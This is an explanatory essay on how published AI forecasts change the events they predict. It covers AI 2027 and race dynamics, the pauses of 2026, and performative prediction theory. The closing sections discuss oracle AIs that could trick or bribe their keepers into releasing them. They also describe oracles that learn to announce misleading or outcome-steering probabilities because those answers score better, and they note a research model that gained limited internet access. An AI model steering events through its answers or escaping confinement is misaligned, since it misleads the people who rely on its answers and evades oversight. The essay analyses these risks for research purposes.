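The AI Futures Project reported that AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors within weeks, and members of the team gave talks at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. Its most important documented reader is Vice President JD Vance, who mentioned having read it in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

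This answer is weak evidence that the scenario promoted a race or that it made a pause thinkable, though people have cited it for both. President Trump ordered a policy of American dominance in AI in January 2025, and in February Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Both came before *AI 2027*. If reading it changed Vance's mind at all, it seems to have made him less certain, but one can't learn much from two remarks to different audiences.

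### Do such publications promote the race they describe?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and that American talk of a race could provoke one. His argument recalls the missile gap, when American fears of a Soviet lead that did not exist fed an arms race. An added worry here is that Chinese officials read American essays about a race and may respond to them.

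The writer Gyges criticised *AI 2027* as mostly a thriller about competition with China. In Gyges's reading, OpenBrain's American competitors fade out and only American AI ever turns out to be safe, so safety and an American victory look like the same aim. Gyges thought readers such as Vance would take the story as a warning about China, regardless of its footnotes.

The footnote responds to a charge about intentions, and there is no good reason to disbelieve it. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because of concerns about safety. But whether a forecast is self-fulfilling depends on its effects. The plot is a better defence than the footnote, because the company causes the catastrophe when, because it fears China, it refuses to slow down. Anyone who reads to the end learns that winning the race is no use if the winner can't control its AI. But most people who hear about a long scenario never read it,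 and if they hear only that America and China will be racing for superintelligence in 2027, they may well draw the opposite lesson.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complained instead that both hopes and fears of AGI help companies and defence contractors sell their products and policies. He quoted both publications as examples. He put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero, which looks much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. His point about incentives doesn't depend on that estimate. It fits the Air Force in 1957 quite well but Kokotajlo less well, since he wants the industry to slow down.

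### A plan meant to defeat a forecast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it wants people to bring about. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries scale up slowly and publish everything except the models.

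If governments adopted the plan, the forecast of 2030 would be self-defeating in the way its publishers hope. They don't seem to count on it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. (In a Lawfare podcast he discussed why he had already changed his estimate of the chance that policymakers will adopt it.)

The race models help explain why the plan combines openness with a limit on speed. If companies published only how capable their models were, close rivals might race harder. Publishing the research itself, however, would let everyone use every discovery. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies publish late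 and keep some things back, so a limit on speed would still be useful.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

A warning meant to slow AI down can have the opposite effect. In Ding's model, a company that discovers a dangerous capability can warn others, who then protect themselves. But such discoveries are more common at advanced companies, so a rival who hears the warning also learns that it may be falling behind. Suppose 70% of companies with such discoveries are ahead, and the rival would speed up if it thought the other company had at least a 50% chance of being ahead. If every company had to publish its discoveries, each warning would make the rival speed up. When warnings are voluntary, companies with a lead keep quiet more often because they have more to lose by giving one. A warning is then weaker evidence of a lead, and the rival may speed up after only some warnings.

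Even so, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident on balance if the company gives them only to prevent one, because it wouldn't provoke its rival unless warning lowered that risk overall. This may not hold if the company also gets a reward for warning, such as a subsidy.

The obvious real case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity tools shortly afterwards, but it had existed since February. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A forecast from outside the companies should affect rivals less, since an outsider has no secret lead to reveal.

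### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. The reasons they gave provide only limited evidence that forecasters' calls for a slowdown influenced them.

- On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios reported it in a story about the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules.
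- From September 20 to October 1 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company explained this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).
- On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

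An incident set off the September pause, which would probably have happened even if nobody had ever published a timeline. Amodei's delay is more likely to have been influenced by forecasts, because a company that delays training without an incident must be acting on an expectation. METR had reported the acceleration at Anthropic less than four weeks earlier. But Anthropic's leaders had been predicting powerful AI for years, so the company hardly needed an outside forecast.

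In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies haven't stopped. On Lifland's August forecast, three days correspond to roughly a tenth of a percentage point of probability. If a forecast did persuade Amodei, it was self-defeating by about that much. The delay may affect safety more than it affects the date, if Anthropic uses the extra time well.

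Gan's model gives a more general reason to expect little from a single company slowing down. When one company slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way. In the main calculation, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a rule that bound them all, this would take 69 months. These numbers are illustrative, and Gan took several of the inputs from the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently support the project's views. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on September 29, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

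### Whether to publish short timelines

Armstrong and colleagues ended their paper by calling knowledge of capabilities an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. Some people would apply the same reasoning to timelines. If a short timeline makes companies and governments race, a forecaster who believes in one might do better to keep quiet.

But withholding forecasts wouldn't produce the ignorance that makes the race safe in the model. The leading companies would still know how capable their own models were and hear rumours about one another. The people who knew less as a result would mostly be those who might slow the race down, such as legislators and the public. Company leaders would also keep giving dates in interviews, with no forecasts from outside the industry to compare them with. On this point the case for publishing seems stronger.

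Some campaigners for a pause object to timelines because they think the danger is already clear enough to act on, and that arguing about dates frightens newcomers without helping them to do anything. Some people abandon a good project because it wouldn't produce results until 2029 and they have read that AGI will come in 2028, although the project would still be valuable if AGI came later than forecast. Others reply that officials with many other problems do take notice of careful forecasts, and that most of the people who could act don't yet expect powerful AI within a decade.

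The most important factors in the race models are how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth. Readers can't learn either directly from a published date. So a forecaster who wants to avoid encouraging a race should probably worry less about the date than about what she writes about China or the benefits of finishing a few months ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

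It would also help if forecasters said what kind of date they were giving, since congressmen in the 1950s confused the missiles the Soviet Union could build with those it would probably build. Kokotajlo and colleagues named *AI 2027* after the single year they thought most likely. In November 2025, to prevent misunderstandings, they added a note to the page explaining that their median dates had been somewhat later.

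## Performative stability and performative optimality

To publish a correct probability, a forecaster has to find a fixed point, a number that is still right after people have reacted to it. But machine learning researchers usually judge a predictor by its average error, and the forecast with the lowest average error may not be a fixed point. In the small example, the fixed point is 0.4, but announcing 0 gives a smaller expected error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines both standards for predictors in general and proves conditions under which they nearly agree.

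### A model that changes its own data

Most machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. A bank that wants to predict loan defaults, for example, chooses the model with the lowest average error on records of past loans. But once the bank uses the model, it charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. The defaults it sees therefore depend partly on which model it chose.

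Perdomo and colleagues describe this with a distribution map, D(θ). θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appear once the model with those parameters is in use. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's error on a case *z*, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from D(θ).

θ appears twice because a change of model changes both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. This comparison scores each rival on the data that the rival would have produced. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that *this* model produced.

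Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The bank can deploy a model, collect data on the loans that follow, and see whether training on that data produces the same model. To check optimality, it would have to know how every other model would have affected its borrowers.

The usual way to cope with shifting data is to retrain. The bank deploys a model, fits a new one to the data that follow, deploys that, and repeats. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

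A timeline forecast fits the framework as a model with one parameter, the announced probability *p*. The only data point is the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the capability arrives by the date and 0 if it doesn't. Under D(*p*), *y* is 1 with probability *g*(*p*). With *g*(*p*) held fixed, predicting that probability minimizes the expected squared error, (*y* − *p*)², so retraining replaces *p* with *g*(*p*). A stable forecast is therefore a fixed point of *g*, where *g*(*p*) = *p*.

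### When retraining settles down

The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* uses three constants.

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond. If two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. (The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of probability into another.) For a straight-line reaction function, ε is the steepness of the line, so it is 0.5 in the small example.
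- The strong convexity γ is the least rate at which the loss curves upwards as the model changes. If γ is large, a small change in the data can't move the best model far.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof shows that each round brings any two models closer together:

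1. Take two models a distance *d* apart. The data they produce differ by at most ε*d*.
2. Retrain on the second model's data. At the new model this gives, the average loss over those data is flat, because it is at its minimum. (The full proof also covers minimums at the edge of the allowed range.)
3. Keep that new model and average its loss over the first model's data instead. The data have moved by at most ε*d*, so the slope of the loss is now at most βε*d*.
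4. Retraining on the first model's data leads to the point where this second average is flat. The slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point, so the two retrained models are at most βε*d*/γ apart.

One round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated rounds converge to the same model from every starting point.

For squared error, the slope of the loss is 2(*p* − *y*). It changes by 2 for each unit of *p* or *y*, so γ and β are both 2 and the condition is that ε is below 1. The small example meets this condition because its ε is 0.5.

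All of the conditions are necessary. Suppose the loss is *y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome *y* is always one hundredth of θ. If θ is positive, so is *y*, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes *y* negative, so the next round gives θ = 1, and retraining keeps alternating between the two ends. The stable point is 0, but retraining never reaches it unless it starts there. The model's influence on *y* is tiny, but the loss is linear in θ, and without curvature even a small change in *y* can move the minimum from one end to the other.

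Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using data on about 18,000 people. The simulated applicants could adjust three of their ten recorded features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little, and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. Only the setting with the least adjustment met the theorem's condition, so the condition is probably stricter than a problem like this needs.

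### Lower error from a wrong forecast

In the small example, the event happens with probability *g* and gives an error of (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the error is *p*². The expected error is therefore

*g*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *g*)*p*² = *g* − 2*gp* + *p*².

With *g* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, the terms in *p*² cancel and the expected error is 0.2 + 0.1*p*. The performatively optimal forecast is therefore 0, with an expected error of 0.2, compared with 0.24 at the fixed point. But this forecast calls the event impossible when its probability after the announcement is still 0.2.

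We can see why by writing the same error as *g*(1 − *g*) + (*p* − *g*)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. The second is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the event's actual probability *g*.

| Announced *p* | Real probability | Unpredictability | Squared miss | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
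| 0 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.30 |

Moving the forecast from 0.4 to 0 adds 0.04 to the forecaster's loss because she is now wrong by 20 percentage points, but it also subtracts 0.08 because the event has become easier to predict.

An example from *Performative Prediction* shows the same kind of exaggeration in both directions at once. A predictor handles two kinds of case. If it announces 50% for every case, the outcome occurs in 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second. For every 10 points it moves an announcement away from 50%, the real frequency moves 2.5 points in the same direction. (The formulas are Perdomo and colleagues', and these numbers are one choice that fits them.) The stable predictor announces about 77% and 23%, and is right.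 The optimal predictor announces 90% and 10%, although the real frequencies are then 80% and 20%.

Stable and optimal models can't be far apart if reactions are weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. On the stable model's data, switching to the optimal model a distance *d* away raises the error by at least γ*d*²/2. The optimal model has a lower error on its own data, but those data differ from the stable model's by at most ε*d*, so the difference can offset at most *L*ε*d* of that increase. Therefore γ*d*²/2 is at most *L*ε*d*, which gives the bound.

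For a single probability under squared error, *L* is 1 and γ is 2, so the distance is at most the steepness of the reaction function. In the small example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. If half the audience ignores the forecast, the stable forecast is one third and the optimal one is 0.25. If the slope is 0.015, the earlier rough estimate for investors who raise their spending once, a stable forecast of 0.3 goes with an optimal forecast of 0.297, a difference no reader would notice.

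### A stable forecast can be the worst one

Stronger reactions change the picture completely. Take

*g*(*p*) = 0.125 + 0.75*p*.

The fixed point is 0.5, and retraining still converges to it because the slope is below 1. But the expected error is now 0.125 + 0.5*p* − 0.5*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, where it equals 0.125, and highest at the stable forecast of 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

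Retraining steadily increases the forecaster's expected error here. If she starts at 0.1, she finds that the real probability is 0.2, announces that, finds that it is now 0.275, and so on. Each revision corrects the last miss, but her expected error rises from 0.17 to 0.205 to 0.225 and on towards 0.25, because her announcements push the event's probability towards 0.5.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this can happen in general, and that the gap between the stable model's error and the best possible error can be arbitrarily large. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose opinions are confirmed by people she has influenced. They also showed that, under a condition on the data that holds for a coin with a straight-line reaction, the performative risk is guaranteed to be bowl-shaped, with its lowest point easy to find, if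 ε is at most γ/(2β). That is half the limit for retraining to converge. For squared error the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The small example has a slope of 0.5, exactly at the first limit, which is why its expected error is a straight line. At a slope of 0.75, the expected error is shaped like an upside-down bowl, but retraining still converges.

So a forecaster who wants low error has to work out how people will react before she announces anything. Miller and colleagues suggest first estimating the reaction from the results of several different deployments, then choosing the model with the lowest error according to that estimate. Errors in the estimate can lead to the wrong choice of model.

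Forecasts of quantities can behave better than forecasts of probabilities. One of their examples is a forecaster who predicts the margin of an election, where the forecast shifts the margin but leaves the random noise around it alone. In such cases the performative risk can be bowl-shaped however strong the reaction. A simple version applies to timelines. Suppose that a forecast of *T* years makes a capability arrive after 2 + 0.5*T* years on average, give or take an error whose spread doesn't depend on *T*. The expected squared error is then (2 − 0.5*T*)² plus a constant, and it is lowest at *T* = 4, which is also the fixed point. A forecaster who gives a date gains nothing by being wrong, because she can't make the date any more predictable. (If her forecast also narrowed the range of likely dates, for example by coordinating suppliers, the conflict would return.)

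Neither standard measures whether the outcome is good. In the second example, announcing 0 and announcing 1 have the same expected error, but the event has a probability of 0.125 after the first and 0.875 after the second. If the event is a serious accident with an AI system, announcing 0 is much better for the public than announcing 1. Announcing 0.5 is also much better for the public than announcing 1, even though 1 is optimal and 0.5 has the highest expected error. One could instead use a loss that measures how good the outcome is, as Perdomo notes in the 2025 paper on predicting social events, but a system that minimises such a loss is choosing outcomes and no longer just predicting them. Even without such a loss, an oracle scored on squared error would have a reason to prefer 0 or 1 to 0.5, which is why its incentives are a concern.

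### Predictions that no data can refute

Someone who saw only the forecaster's records from the second example would find nothing wrong with them, because she announced 50% every time and the event happened half the time.

The randomised predictors that Perdomo showed how to find for any reaction function can pass much stricter tests, which compare predictions with outcomes within many groups of cases and separately at different levels of the prediction. To build a predictor that passes every test on a chosen list, a forecaster can run an algorithm that revises its predictions after every outcome, keep each version, and pick one at random for each new case. The remaining discrepancy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outcomes. If outcomes are yes-or-no, the loss is squared error, and the list of tests is suitable, such a predictor is also performatively stable.

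Perdomo gives an example of how much accuracy such a predictor can give up. The real probability is the announced one plus 0.01 if the announcement is at most 0.5, and minus 0.01 if it is higher. As with the train to Dover, a predictor can match the outcomes almost perfectly by switching at random, here between 0.5 and a number just above it. No continuous test can distinguish its predictions from the truth, but its expected error is 0.25. A forecaster who always announced 0, or always 1, would have an expected error of 0.01.

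This result seems the most important one for anyone who hopes to judge an influential predictor by its track record. Forecasting sites and their users usually look first at calibration, the match between announced probabilities and observed frequencies. But calibration can't show how much better the predictions could have been if the predictor had announced different probabilities, because nobody observed the outcomes that would have followed.

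### Finding a stable point in practice

When the data react strongly to the model, a stable model may exist but be too hard to compute. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, finding even a roughly stable model with many parameters is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem that probably has no fast solution. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. The change is abrupt, since fast methods work when εβ/γ is at most 1 or very slightly above it.

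The forecaster can avoid this difficulty when she is forecasting a single probability. A straight-line reaction that stays between 0 and 1 can't have a slope above 1. If the reaction is a steep curve, she can still close in on a fixed point by halving the search range with each trial, which works for any continuous reaction. In the small example, she announces 0.5, sees that the real probability is 0.45, and looks lower. She then tries 0.25, sees 0.325, and looks higher.

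For larger models, randomising helps a great deal. A learner's regret is its total error minus the total error of the best single model in hindsight, and many standard algorithms guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that picking at random among the models produced by any such algorithm gives a mixture that is stable to within the regret per round. This holds however people react, because the algorithms keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a reacting public can't be worse than that.

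One such algorithm is ordinary retraining on *all* the data so far instead of only the latest. When *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, this stops the forecasts from alternating forever between 0.8 and 0.2. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 and then announces the average of all past results goes to 0.8, then to 0.5 (the average of 0.8 and 0.2), and stays there. The Holmes and Moriarty case is harder because their reaction jumps at 0.5, but the forecaster's averages still converge to 0.5.

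Each round requires deploying another model, which can be expensive. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to roughly *d* log(1/*a*), where *d* is now the number of parameters and *a* is the acceptable error. Their method resembles the halving above. Each deployment rules out part of the remaining space, and a final calculation gives the weights for a mixture. They also prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the mixture's models is a stable model, so the randomness is needed only when reactions are strong.

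Hardt shows that if the reaction is a straight line, the ratio of two successive revisions gives its slope. The forecaster can then calculate the fixed point after two rounds instead of continuing to revise. In the small example, the forecasts 0, 0.2 and 0.3 rise by 0.2 and then by 0.1, so the slope is 0.5 and the fixed part is 0.2.

Hardt also asks what retraining converges to when a model's influence is very strong. Suppose that 90% of what makes people click on an item is its place in the ranking and 10% is its quality. Hardt proves that if each round of retraining penalises large predictions, or rescales them to a fixed overall size, the ranking eventually follows quality, whatever the first ranking was. This happens because the first ranking's effect fades a little every round, while quality contributes the same amount each time. The scale of the predictions is still distorted.

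If this carried over to AI forecasts, the order in which capabilities arrive would be easier to predict than their dates. But that result depends on every item having the same feedback strength. Suppose a coding capability has the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5*p* and a robotics capability has 0.3 + 0.1*p*. Robotics has the larger fixed part, but the stable forecasts are 0.4 for coding and 0.33 for robotics. Some forecasts attract money much more readily than others, so such a reversal seems quite likely.

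### How much of this applies to AI timelines

These theorems describe a predictor that one organisation deploys repeatedly, with plenty of data after each deployment, but the first arrival of an AI capability happens only once.

| Result | What it needs | For the date of one capability |
|---|---|---|
| A stable forecast exists | a continuous reaction | holds, unless a few actors decide the outcome |
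| Stable and optimal forecasts are close | a low limit on the slope | holds |
| A stable forecast can have the highest error | a slope above one half | holds as a warning, but such a slope is unlikely |
| Retraining converges | a slope below 1 and data from every round | holds only as a calculation on paper |
| Methods can learn stable mixtures from data | many rounds of outcomes | fails |

Expected error still makes sense for an event that happens once, so the definitions carry over, as do the results about the properties of the reaction function. The results about learning that function fail because the forecaster gets no feedback. If she announces 0.3 in January and 0.4 in June, nobody tells her in between what the real probability was. A randomised forecast is also of little use for a single date, since readers would see only the number that was drawn. Perhaps a site with thousands of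 questions about AI could use the methods for learning stable mixtures if it treated the questions as one large set. Its stable predictions would then be right on average across the set, with no guarantee about the date that people care about most.

Forecasters revise before the event, but their revisions aren't retraining. Perdomo and colleagues require that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, but a timeline forecast has lasting effects. If a forecast of 0.8 persuades a company to build a data centre, the building is still there when the forecaster lowers her number to 0.4. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to reactions that depend on the whole history of past models, but the extended result still needs many rounds of outcomes.

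Real forecast revisions also respond to news, which makes Hardt's two-round method unreliable. The Metaculus median moved 42 months later between February and October 2025, then 35 months earlier by July 2026. Faster AI progress than people had expected explains this reversal much better than a self-defeating effect does. Yet the ratio of the two revisions, taken literally, gives a slope of −0.83, which would make AI forecasts strongly self-defeating. Hardt notes that the ratio stops working when the fixed part drifts, as it constantly does in AI.

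This leaves the sensitivity unknown. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate it by making small deliberate changes to a deployed model, and how to put a margin of error on the stable point. An error in one round changes the data for the next, so margins that count only the latest round's sampling error can be much too narrow. But the method needs a large sample in every round. If someone could announce 0.3 for a random half of a set of similar questions and 0.7 for the other half, and the slope were 0.5, roughly 90 questions in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With a slope of 0.015, it would take roughly 90,000 in each half. If forecasts have only a small effect on AI progress, nobody is likely to measure it from outcomes, but an effect that small also hardly matters to which forecast is best.

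The presence of many forecasters helps more than one might expect. Suppose readers respond to the average of all published forecasts, so that the real probability is 0.2 plus half the average. If everyone announces a fixed point, they all still announce 0.4. Now suppose that each forecaster wants the lowest expected error and takes the others' forecasts as given. A single forecaster would announce 0. With *n* forecasters, where *n* is at least 2, the forecast from which nobody wants to move is

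(0.4*n* − 0.5)/(*n* − 1),

which is 0.3 for two forecasters and about 0.39 for ten. Each has too little influence to make the event more predictable, so each does best by being nearly right. Competition brings the optimal forecast close to the stable one without anyone intending it. Farina and Perdomo prove something related for predictors that learn from data. If each predictor uses a no-regret algorithm, their joint record becomes stable for all of them, however their influences combine.

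The calculation assumes that readers weigh all the forecasts equally. If most readers follow one famous forecaster, that person is nearly in the position of the single forecaster. The same would be true of an AI system that most people consulted. The danger grows with what researchers call the system's performative power, which is how much it can change outcomes by changing its predictions.

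## Why an AI rewarded for accurate predictions might steer events

Researchers first proposed oracles as a safe way to use very capable AI. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), says that superintelligent "genies", which try to grant their owners' wishes, are obviously dangerous, as are systems that act on their own goals. An oracle, which only answers questions, appears safer because people would still decide what to do with its answers. Its only task would be to answer correctly, so nobody would have to teach it everything that humans value.

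In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) found considerable problems with controlling even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bostrom returned to oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Using AI this way became more practical with language models, which are first trained to predict text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argued that giving these models carefully chosen things to predict was the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of them.

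One danger is that an oracle talks its way out of confinement. Even a perfectly sealed system affects the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, and a clever enough one might trick or bribe its keepers into releasing it. But an oracle could also do harm without any wish to escape, if the answers that score best are ones that change events. The worry depends on four things being true:

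1. The oracle's answers affect the outcomes they are about.
2. The answer with the best expected score isn't honest, or there are several honest answers and some score better than others.
3. Training selects systems for their scores on outcomes that their own answers affected.
4. The system can find the answers that score best.

An honest answer here means a fixed point.

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a forecasting system is intended only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the story's main passages and sorts the ways the system goes wrong. People vote and trade on its answers, so stocks rise when it predicts a rise. The narrator then imagines Orwell's permanent tyranny coming about without politics or spite, because "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome". In another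 passage, part of the system has begun to think strategically. It manipulates some answers but survives training because it supplies enough useful information to make up for the errors.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, since people consult an oracle to act on what they hear. In 2014, a forecast that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 helped prompt the international response that prevented them. Heitzig doesn't consider this influence a fault. On that view, the concern is that an oracle may have several self-consistent answers available and could learn to steer events by choosing among them.

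### Scores that favour predictable worlds

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Most other work on scoring rules has relied on it.

The assumption fails in the running example. An oracle scored on squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, would answer 0 rather than the honest 0.4, because its expected error would be 0.20 instead of 0.24.

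Even an honest oracle can have an incentive to steer towards predictable events. Suppose people follow the oracle so closely that 0.5 and 0.95 are both fixed points, meaning that either forecast would be correct if announced. (A continuous curve would normally have a third fixed point between them, with an expected error between theirs.) The expected error at a fixed point is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.0475 for 0.95. An oracle that picks the better-scoring forecast will therefore announce 0.95 and make the capability 95% likely to arrive. If 0.05 were also a fixed point, it would score exactly as well as 0.95, because the score depends on how predictable the outcome is and not on which outcome it is.

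*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The paper's reaction function, which gives the probability of a run after each prediction, has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Predictions of 10% and 90% have the same expected error, 0.09, so an oracle that had to be honest would have no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. Without that restriction, the best-scoring prediction under the paper's formula is that a run is certain. Depositors then run on the bank with a probability of 94.6%, and the expected error falls to 0.054.

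Sometimes there is no honest answer. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) considers a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The table gives the expected squared error of four predictions for such a patient.

| Predicted risk | Extra care? | Real risk | Expected error |
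|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | no | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | yes | 20% | 0.65 |

A prediction of exactly 70% scores best, since no higher number keeps the patient from getting the extra care. A predictor that always reported 70% would look somewhat too optimistic, and nobody reading its record would see that most of these patients could have lived.

### How far the best-scoring answer can be from the truth

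In the running example, raising the announced probability *p* slightly changes the expected error at a rate of

2(*p* − *g*(*p*)) + slope × (1 − 2*p*),

where the slope is that of the reaction function at *p*. The first part is the effect of changing the answer while the event's probability stays the same. The second is the effect of changing the event. At the best-scoring answer the two parts cancel, unless that answer is 0 or 1, which gives

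*p* − *g*(*p*) = slope × (*p* − ½).

So the oracle's best-scoring answer differs from the real probability by the slope times the answer's distance from one half. If the slope is positive, the error is always toward more certainty. For instance, if half of the audience ignores the oracle, so that the slope is 0.25, the best-scoring answer of 25% is about six percentage points below the real probability of about 31%.

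The formula also shows that the problem is general, because the miss is zero only if the answer is exactly one half or the reaction function is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. For a smooth reaction function drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring answer is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range.

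The best-scoring answer can't be wrong by more than half the slope. For straight-line reactions with an upward slope, the error can reach that limit for slopes up to 0.5, where the limit is 25 points. At steeper slopes, the largest possible error shrinks because almost anything the oracle announces comes nearly true. With a slope of 0.9, the best-scoring answer is never more than five points wrong, but the oracle can raise the event's probability by 90 points by answering 1 instead of 0. A small error therefore isn't evidence that an oracle has little influence.

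A different scoring rule can remove nearly all the error on yes-or-no questions. Let *G*(*q*) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when the event has probability *q*. For any smooth proper rule, the miss is the slope times *G*′/*G*″ (again unless the answer is 0 or 1). *G*′ measures how much the forecaster gains when the event becomes more likely, and *G*″ measures how heavily the rule penalizes misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, for which *G*(*q*) can be e^(*kq*). The ratio is then 1/*k* everywhere, so a designer can make the miss arbitrarily small by raising *k*. With *k* = 50, the best-scoring answer in the running example is 0.42 and the real probability is 0.41.

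But a rule this accurate penalizes errors very unevenly. With *k* = 50, the same misreport lowers the oracle's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Training would concentrate on the probabilities where errors are penalized most and might leave the oracle quite bad at questions near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such accuracy has this defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

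The exponential rule also doesn't stop the oracle from choosing between fixed points. Since e^(*kq*) rises with *q*, the highest fixed point scores best, and in the bank example that point is the bank run. The designer could reverse the rule so that the lowest fixed point scores best. That would be good for the bank's depositors, but she would then be using the scoring rule to decide what happens.

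Even this remedy fails when a question has three or more possible outcomes, such as whether a capability will arrive in 2027, in 2028, or later. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error for such questions. When the oracle has little influence, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence.

They also simulated predictions with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score and 948 randomly generated linear reactions. The average distance between the best-scoring prediction and the real probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. A quarter of the distances were above 0.138, and another quarter were below 0.042. The size of the error depended more on the location of the fixed point than on the strength of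 the reaction. Their fitted line implies an average reaction strength of about 0.56, so these errors apply to an oracle that people follow closely.

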